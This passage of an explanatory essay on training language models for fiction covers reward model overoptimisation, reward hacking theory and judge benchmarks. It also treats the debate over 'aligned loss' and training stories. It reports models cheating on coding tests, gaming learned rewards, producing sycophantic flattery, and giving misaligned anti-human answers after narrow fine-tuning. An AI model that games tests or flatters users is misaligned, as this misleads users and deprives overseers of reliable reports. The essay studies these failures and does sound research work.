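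They argue that bell-curve errors can't be the whole explanation, because such errors alone would never make the gold score fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces text unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. At the rate Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid their judges, with one judge per comparison, 2,000 comparisons of short passages would cost $15,000, and the 90,000 that Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments would cost $675,000.

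In these experiments, penalising drift worked like stopping the training early. The model drifted less, but at any given distance from the starting point its gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula suggests that collecting new comparisons during training would help more. If the same total distance $d$ is divided into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

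The problem persists without a reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their results followed the same formula as those of reinforcement learning. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Predicting when the decline will start is still difficult. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a formula for its effect.

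These experiments also leave out a source of error that matters a great deal for writing. They treat the gold model's scores as the truth, but a person's judgement may differ from what that person wants. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. In the discussion of Turner's post, one commenter doubted that people's desires match what is good, and that their evaluations match their desires.

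In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were real human judgements of the model's own output, but a user who shows a chatbot a first novel may well give a thumbs-up to lavish praise and still be worse off for believing it.

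### When a score can't be gamed

A developer might hope to find a score that is simpler than true quality but still safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls a score and the true reward hackable if some change to the model would raise one and lower the other, and unhackable otherwise.

Their first example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the reward and the owner's preferences are an unhackable pair, because switching from one set of rooms to another never increases the reward while making the result worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have the two rooms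 clean. A rubric for stories has the same problem if it scores only voice while readers care equally about voice, plot and ending.

A language model is harder to reward safely than this robot because it chooses at random. Suppose it can write three stories, and the judge puts them in the correct order:

| Story | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 10 | 10 |
| Decent | 6 | 4 |
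| Bad | 0 | 0 |

A model that always writes the decent story has a true quality of 6 and a score of 4. A model that writes the brilliant story half the time and the bad one otherwise averages 5 on both. Training on the score would favour the second model, even though the judge ranks the stories correctly. To prevent this, the judge must also get the relative distances between stories right.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If a model can assign any probabilities to its actions, a score and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all possible models identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds if we consider only models with nearly the highest possible score. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Text generation fits these assumptions if the text has a maximum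 length and the "situation" is all the text so far.

The theorem shows that some harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent model that scores poorly and that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They still recommend using learned rewards only to train a model in a controlled setting, then checking the model separately before releasing it.

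Skalse and colleagues show a weaker guarantee, that a useful unhackable score exists for any finite set of models. A developer choosing among ten checkpoints needs a judge whose average scores rank those ten correctly, which is much easier than scoring every possible model correctly. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a score, or to tell whether a particular reward model is one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition. The score must correlate with true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By this definition, the judge with the blind spot causes reward hacking with 1,000 drafts but not with 100. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward corrected by its method cannot be hacked in this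 sense. This guarantee is useful for safety but is of little use for good writing, since a model that writes no better than before would satisfy it.

Limiting the amount of selection gives another simple guarantee, because best-of-$N$ can make any type of draft at most $N$ times as common as it was among the original drafts. If one draft in 1,000 has a fault that the judge misses, then at most 10% of the texts chosen from 100 drafts can have that fault. But to use this bound, the developer has to know roughly how common the fault is, and a fault that appears once in 1,000 drafts is easy to miss.

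### How well automatic judges predict readers' choices

The best evidence on reward models for fiction comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). It pairs stories that people wrote for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and treats the story with more votes as the better one. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and the training set has another 43,827.

The researchers chose the pairs carefully because votes also reflect things other than quality. They used only pairs in which the newer story had won, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. These precautions mattered more than the quantity of data. A small reward model trained without the adjustment for time reached only 65% accuracy, and one trained without the adjustment for length reached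 70% and mostly chose the longer story, even though both were trained on many times more pairs.

Reward models trained on the carefully chosen pairs predicted the winner 78% of the time. The best general-purpose chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73% without special training, and several small open models scored between 56% and 66%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict reduced accuracy to 72%.

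If scores and quality follow bell curves, an accuracy of 78% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would on average be 1.93 standard deviations above the mean in quality. An accuracy of 73% would give 1.66. These figures are probably optimistic, because Fein and colleagues left out pairs with similar numbers of votes, which would have been harder to judge. Quality here means popularity with one group of Reddit users.

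Fein and colleagues then tested a reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Forty-six crowd workers compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

Fein and colleagues say this confirms that the reward model works on AI stories. The result does show some ability, but it is surprisingly weak for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. With a correlation of 0.77, those two stories should differ in quality by about 3.6 standard deviations. Perhaps the models' stories were so similar that even the best and worst differed little, or perhaps the reward model was much less accurate on AI stories than on human ones. The crowd workers may also have disagreed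 with each other, as lay readers often do. In any of these cases, a developer who used this reward model to train a writing model should expect much less improvement than 78% accuracy suggests.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sets a harder test. It uses 263 pairs of AI texts in which both texts have correct grammar, no factual errors and similar lengths, so a judge that mainly detects mistakes or counts words should do badly. Eleven professional evaluators, who had eight hours of training, scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

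*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models do pick up such shortcuts, relying too heavily on surface features, and traced this to the preference data. Adding pairs in which the worse response had the misleading feature reduced average miscalibration by only 6.9%. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes people's written critiques in the training of judges, and uses LitBench as one of its tests. A critique can include the reason a story lost, such as a predictable ending, which is missing from a bare comparison.

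Some current judges appear to have a blind spot similar to the imaginary one. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that in tests by Christoph Heilig, a German researcher, OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. Training a writer on such ratings would reward it for producing nonsense. Measuring a judge's average agreement with readers on Reddit stories would do little to reveal the problem, because few people post this kind of text there and fewer vote for it.

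### When judges favour familiar text

People's judgements can also have biases that more careful labelling wouldn't remove. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that people who compare texts tend to favour the more familiar one, a tendency they call typicality bias. They argue that this bias is a major reason why chatbots' responses are so alike.

The formula for the perfect minimiser shows how a small bias could have a large effect. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus $a$ times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, so that familiar text gets a bonus. The best possible model then has

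$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $q$ is the true quality. Among equally good responses, training raises the original probabilities to the power $1+a/\beta$ and rescales them. Suppose the starting model compares time to a river 40% of the time, a thief 30%, a healer 20% and a loan 10%, and all four metaphors are equally good. If $a$ is four times $\beta$, the power is 5, and the trained model uses the river 79% of the time and the loan less than 0.1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have had the same effect, except that the trained model has the change built into its weights.

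This explanation is plausible but may not be the only one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes and cites research in which responses became less varied at every stage of post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies how chatbots reuse names such as Elara and Elias, cites a study that found that imitation training preserved variety and attributed its loss to training on preferences. That conflicts with the results of Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose models' stories became more predictable during imitation training and hardly changed afterwards. They measured the predictability of each story rather than the variety among many stories, which may explain some of the difference.

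Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot for several responses at once, with a probability for each. This needs no new training, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many different answers.

A developer could instead build the earlier check for uniformity into training by having judges compare sets of ten stories and having the reward model score each set as a whole. The reward model would then give a lower score to a writer that called every heroine Elara, which it couldn't do if it scored each story separately. Each judgement would take ten times as much reading, which is practical for passages but probably not for novels.

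## Stating what the loss is expected to teach

Training on the scores of a judge with no blind spots and no bias towards familiar text would avoid many of the failures of reward models, but it wouldn't fully determine what the model learns. In some experiments, the scoring was correct or stayed the same, yet the trained models still behaved differently.

### Good answers that taught a bad habit

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to give a model a bad habit by training it only on good answers. Turner also wrote the 2022 post that questioned the phrase "aligned loss". The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few tests each. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating, that is, by giving the wrong answer that test expected. The researchers wanted programs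 that solved the problem honestly.

They first collected responses under a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) that urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. They then removed every response that cheated and trained the model on the honest responses with the system prompt deleted.

Under the system prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time. Azarbal and colleagues took ten responses to each problem, which let them find honest answers even where cheating was common. If the model cheated on 90% of its attempts at a problem, ten attempts would still include at least one honest answer 65% of the time. A language model judged which responses cheated, and the researchers also checked the data by hand. They removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

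The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, although every program in its training data was honest. A copy trained with the system prompt left in place cheated less often than before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the reasoning passages in the training data mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% mentioned that a test was wrong. Training made both this reasoning and the honest programs that followed it more probable. Because the system prompt was absent during training, the model learned to think about passing the tests without being asked to.

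Training on honest examples could increase cheating, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its responses and cheats in half of those, but in only 2% of the others, so it cheats 6.8% of the time overall. Training then raises the share of responses that consider the tests to 50% and lowers the cheating rate in those responses to 30%. The overall rate rises to 16%, even though the model now cheats less often when it thinks about the tests. A model that already thought about the tests in 90% of its responses would start at about 45%, and would fall to 16% if training brought it to the same 50% share and 30% cheating rate.

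Results from other models fit this pattern. When the researchers trained them on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the system prompt, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, deleting the system prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of open models, also links reasoning to later behaviour. It found more misbehaviour on other tasks in a setting where the model reasoned about its shortcut, but that setting also lacked a penalty that the comparison runs had.

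The labels in Azarbal's experiment were perfect only for the programs, but the training also covered the reasoning, which nobody had filtered for thoughts about cheating. Someone who believes a loss can be aligned could reply that this one wasn't, because it favoured the unwanted reasoning. One commenter suggested training on the programs alone and guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this comparison would be valuable but hadn't made it. Their experiment refutes the claim that rewarding the right outcomes is enough, but it doesn't show that every possible loss would have failed.

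They also reported that training on the honest responses without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as standard training on cheats alone. As another commenter pointed out, the standard training kept the system prompt, so it may partly have taught the model to cheat only under that instruction. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests.

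A developer could make the same mistake with fiction. Suppose a model writes planning notes before each story. The developer instructs it to imitate a bestseller, keeps only the stories that turn out to be original, and deletes the instruction before training. Many of the notes for those stories still discuss which famous plot to borrow. A model trained on both the notes and the stories might borrow plots more often than before.

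### The same answers with a different instruction

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt in the opposite way. During training, they added an instruction to show an unwanted trait, and they left it out afterwards. This made the trait less common.

In their simplest example, they took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training question, without changing the answers. After this training, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

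In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. When only the French examples came with an instruction to speak French, it answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The formula for next-token loss shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The loss falls from 4.6 nats to 0.05. If $s$ is the score from which the model calculates that probability, then

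$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=1-p$$

so the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its former strength. The model can already predict the Spanish from the instruction and has little need to become a Spanish speaker.

Two further experiments support this explanation. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't describe the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent it. The researchers also taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after that training.

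The method also has side effects. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although a smaller Qwen model didn't have this problem. In other experiments, some system prompts could still bring out behaviour that the training had apparently suppressed, so a developer can't assume the model never learned it.

Tan and colleagues kept the formula and the answers the same but changed the text the model conditioned on. Under the idealised reading, this is a different data distribution. Every training example now includes the instruction, so the loss doesn't determine how a perfect minimiser would answer without it. When the instruction is removed, the model speaks English, although anyone who read only the training answers would expect Spanish.

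In another experiment, they trained a model to state unusual preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers (a category that includes anti-human opinions) to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular preferences did not. Including an instruction that described the model as malicious during training, then removing it afterward, greatly reduced the problem. A developer who trains a story-writing model on the unusual tastes of literary experts should therefore also test how it behaves outside fiction.

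### How much the scoring still matters

Changing the scoring can also change a model's behaviour almost completely. *Steering RL Training* compares models trained by reinforcement learning with and without a loophole that let them interfere with their own tests. Models trained with the loophole cheated about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they gave a correct answer but also tried to interfere with the tests. The starting model and the models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

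The starting model also affects what training teaches. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploiting weak tests, then tried them on 13 new types of exploit. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

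The loss alone does not determine what a model will learn. To predict that, a developer also has to describe the training text, the prompts that accompany it, the starting weights and the length of training.

### Whether to keep the phrase "aligned loss"

Turner wants people to stop using the phrase, which he thinks encourages bad habits of thought at best. If a team told him that it had an aligned loss and a model aligned to that loss, he still wouldn't know what to expect when he read the code or examined the model's internal workings. He would rather the team said how the model should think and act, and why training on this loss would produce that thinking.

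Turner later wrote that it is a type error to think a loss captures a goal. He sees a loss as a source of changes to the model, like a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't represent it. In his example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat helps the dog learn what comes next.

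One critic answered with a reward for tic-tac-toe that is +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 otherwise. This reward seems to capture the goal of somebody who wants X to win. Turner accepted the example for the abstract game but not for a physical machine. He pointed out that the reward isn't outer aligned under Hubinger's 2020 definition, because an optimal model could set its own reward to +1, or play perfectly in training and do harm afterwards. He added that this isn't a problem in reality. His example is a good reason to doubt the definition, which excludes a reward that works in practice, but it doesn't show that the looser phrase is meaningless.

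The critic also imagined a function that correctly labels every possible small image of a digit. Turner agreed that this function would provide exactly the desired gradients and that anyone could use it as a classifier, but he said it wasn't the same type of thing as a desire. When asked what type of thing a desire is, he said he didn't know.

The difference in type doesn't settle whether a loss can be aligned with a goal. A French exam and a knowledge of French are also different types of thing, but one exam can still test French better than another, and people can say what they mean by that, for instance that fluent speakers pass and others fail. Turner's objection is stronger when nobody has said what it means for a loss to match a goal. He allowed that making the loss represent the goal more closely might be the best use of research effort, but he thought people had assumed this without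 establishing it.

*Two Notions of a Goal* avoids some of the confusion by separating the success metric that a trainer supplies from the target states that a trained agent acts to reach. For example, a high score from a jury is a success metric, while a finished novel with a satisfying ending could be a target state. The trainer supplies the metric hoping that the agent will acquire certain targets, but the agent may acquire others.

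Paul Christiano defended part of the older way of talking, namely asking whether bad behaviour gets a high loss and so will be corrected given enough time. He agreed that people should also think about how individual training steps shape a model, but said that how they do this matters most. He wanted to see experiments, and said the approach should help predict the behaviour of existing language models.

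The experiment with honest programs partly meets that request. Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, and he credited this suggestion to his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Several commenters thought he claimed too much. One noted that, before 2022, researchers had widely discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another thought that many people would have given the result a reasonable probability once they heard the design, but that coming up with the design deserved most of the credit.

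A third commenter distinguished written reasoning from computation inside the network. The experiment shows that training on a line of written reasoning makes that kind of reasoning more common, but Turner's view is about internal computation. Gradient descent makes whatever change most easily produces the same tokens, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced them. This objection is serious because the experiment measured only text.

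Christiano's question has a mixed answer in this experiment. Cheating raises the loss because a model that cheats gives less probability to the honest programs, and on its own this should reduce cheating. But the same loss also favoured thinking about the tests, and in GPT-4o-mini that effect was larger. Another commenter expected cheating to fall eventually, perhaps to nearly zero, if training continued for much longer. If so, Christiano's "given enough time" would be correct, but a developer with 146 examples and a short run would still get a model that cheats more. The question is most useful when asked about everything the loss scores, including planning notes.

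Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that a reward could reasonably be said to represent an intention. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI that tries to do X but gets one that tries to do something else. Either the AI was rewarded for the wrong behaviour, which he called an outer failure, or it was rewarded for the right behaviour but had the wrong reasons for it, which he called an inner failure. If outer failures are rare or absent, he argued, the reward represents the intention about as well as a reward based on behaviour can. Replacing it with one that sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour, or fails to reward the right behaviour, would seem only to make things worse.

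By Byrnes's standard, the labels on the honest programs represented the researchers' intention, and the increase in cheating was an inner failure. His distinction describes the experiment well. Turner replied that the terms "outer" and "inner" always need further explanation. He would instead say directly that the reward favoured bad behaviour in situations A, B and C, or that training reinforced unwanted thinking behind an action that looked good.

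Byrnes's claim that a less exact reward would only make things worse has exceptions. In the earlier jury example, an untrained network learned nothing because every attempt got the same score. If the jury rewarded grammatical sentences at first, a network that wrote one in every hundred attempts would earn some rewards and could begin to learn. The dog trainer's treat works the same way. Byrnes's argument is more convincing once the model sometimes produces what the developer wants, and he allowed that other changes, such as a different training environment, might also help.

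*Reward Function Design* urges researchers to work out which rewards, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, and cites human social instincts as an encouraging example. This is compatible with much of Turner's position, because researchers can study what different rewards teach without claiming that any reward represents the goal.

Another commenter agreed with most of Turner's post but wanted to keep a word for a confusing problem that nobody yet knows how to state clearly. Turner agreed that people should admit their confusion, but suggested adding that they may have formulated the problem wrongly.

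The phrase does less harm when a researcher uses it to name an open problem, as in "we need to find an aligned loss", than when a developer uses it to claim a solution, as in "our loss is aligned with writing good novels". The same commenter would expect anyone claiming a solution to explain what it means for an algorithm to achieve such a goal, and how the training method finds one that does. That explanation would be close to the statement Turner asked for.

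### Writing down the goal and the rationale

Turner takes his replacement from training stories, a framework by Evan Hubinger, whose definitions of outer alignment started much of this discussion. A training story has two main parts. The training goal is a description of how the finished model should think and act, and the training rationale is the reason to expect the proposed training to produce such a model. The developer can make the story testable by writing down in advance which results would count against each part.

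The following invented example is for a model meant to reach the story target set earlier.

The training goal is a model that decides how a story ends and what the main characters want, then writes a story that follows from those decisions. It doesn't contradict facts it has already established, and doesn't borrow long passages or whole plots from existing stories. The average number of Torrance tests its stories pass is within one of the average for published magazine stories.

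**The training.**

- The developer starts from an open base model, so that outsiders can measure its loss.
- The data are 20,000 licensed magazine stories. Editors write a one-sentence plot and a half-page plan for each, covering the ending and the characters' aims.
- Fine-tuning uses next-token loss on the plan and the story, but not on the one-sentence plot.
- In post-training, trained writers compare pairs of the model's stories in two rounds of 3,000 comparisons. The developer trains a new reward model after each round, then uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model.

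The stories are about five times as long as the passages in the fifty-author experiment. At the same rate per word, 6,000 comparisons would cost about $235,000.

The base model can probably already write literary prose. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the amount of an author's text they trained on made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on magazine stories should therefore mainly teach the model to use an ability it already has. Putting the plan first lets the model choose the murderer before it writes the clues. The comparisons are meant to penalise plot mistakes that barely affect next-token loss.

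The developer can now make predictions before training starts:

| Part of the claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine stories | Trained writers prefer this model to a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary web text | They choose the two equally often |
| Plans | Changing the ending in a plan changes the ending of the story | The old ending survives in 10 or more of 40 trials |
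| Comparisons | Post-training reduces the number of contradictions per story | Reward rises but contradictions don't fall |
| Originality | The stories share no more long passages with older fiction than new human stories do | They share more |
| Behaviour elsewhere | Answers outside fiction stay as honest and harmless as before | Hostile or dishonest answers become more common |

In the test of plans, the developer replaces the ending in each of 40 plans and asks the model to write the stories. A model that follows the new ending 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of keeping the old one in 10 or more stories, so a failed test would be hard to dismiss as bad luck.

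The main test needs more reading. Suppose the number of Torrance tests that a story passes has a standard deviation of 2.5. If the model is really as good as the published writers, the number of stories needed from each side for an 80% chance of showing that it falls less than one test short, at a one-sided 5% level, is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.84)^2\times 2.5^2}{1^2}\approx 77$$

With three experts for each story, this makes about 460 readings.

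The plans also need checking, because training on good stories with bad plans could repeat the mistake in the programming experiment. During reinforcement learning, the developer should count how many plans mention pleasing the judges or borrowing a known plot, even if the stories look fine. Training another copy of the model on the stories without the plans would show what the plans contribute, which is the kind of comparison Azarbal and colleagues had not yet made.

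How the developer interprets one test can depend on the result of another. If the model follows its plans but experts find the stories dull, planning was not enough and the developer needs a different training goal. If the experts like the stories but the endings don't follow the plans, the stories are good for some other reason. A magazine could still publish them, but the developer would have less reason to expect the same training to work for novels, where an unplanned ending is harder to fix.

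A developer who suspects that criticism in the corpus affects the model's fiction could test this by adapting an Anthropic experiment. Researchers there generated two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that never cheats on its tasks and the other a Claude that often does. Neither set contained demonstrations of cheating. They continued training pretrained models on the documents and measured cheating both immediately and after further post-training. The developer could instead use two sets of essays, one praising unresolved endings and the other condemning them. If the two resulting models left their stories unresolved equally often, that would count against a rationale that relied on the essays.

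### Whether the new form is easier to test

The predictions about behaviour are much easier to test than the claim that the loss is aligned. Each has a comparison and a result that would count against it, and a developer can run cheap tests on a small model before paying for the full training run. Christiano's and Byrnes's questions are still useful because a developer can ask, for each part of the training, whether bad stories would get a high loss and whether the wrong story is ever rewarded.

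The predictions about thinking are harder to test. A model might follow a written plan because it understands what the characters want, or because it has learned to repeat words from the plan near the end. Rewording the plan without changing its meaning would distinguish these two explanations, but it wouldn't rule out others. Nobody has a complete account of how human novelists think, and a model could write good novels in a completely different way, so requiring it to think like a novelist could mean rejecting a model that meets the target.

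How much of the model's thinking the training goal should specify therefore depends on what the developer needs to know. A magazine that will read every story before it prints them can judge the stories alone. A company that wants to claim the model will also write good novels, which nobody has tested, needs a reason to expect this. The way the model plans could be part of that reason. The same applies to a claim that the model will stay honest outside fiction.

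Choosing the judges is as difficult under the new form as it was before. The new form also makes it more likely that a true prediction will fail its test by chance. If five independent predictions are all true and each test has a 5% chance of failing anyway, at least one will fail 23% of the time. The developer should therefore decide beforehand which failures would end the project and which would only lead to another test. Otherwise, the developer could explain away every bad result by revising the rationale, and the training story would be no easier to refute than the claim it replaced.
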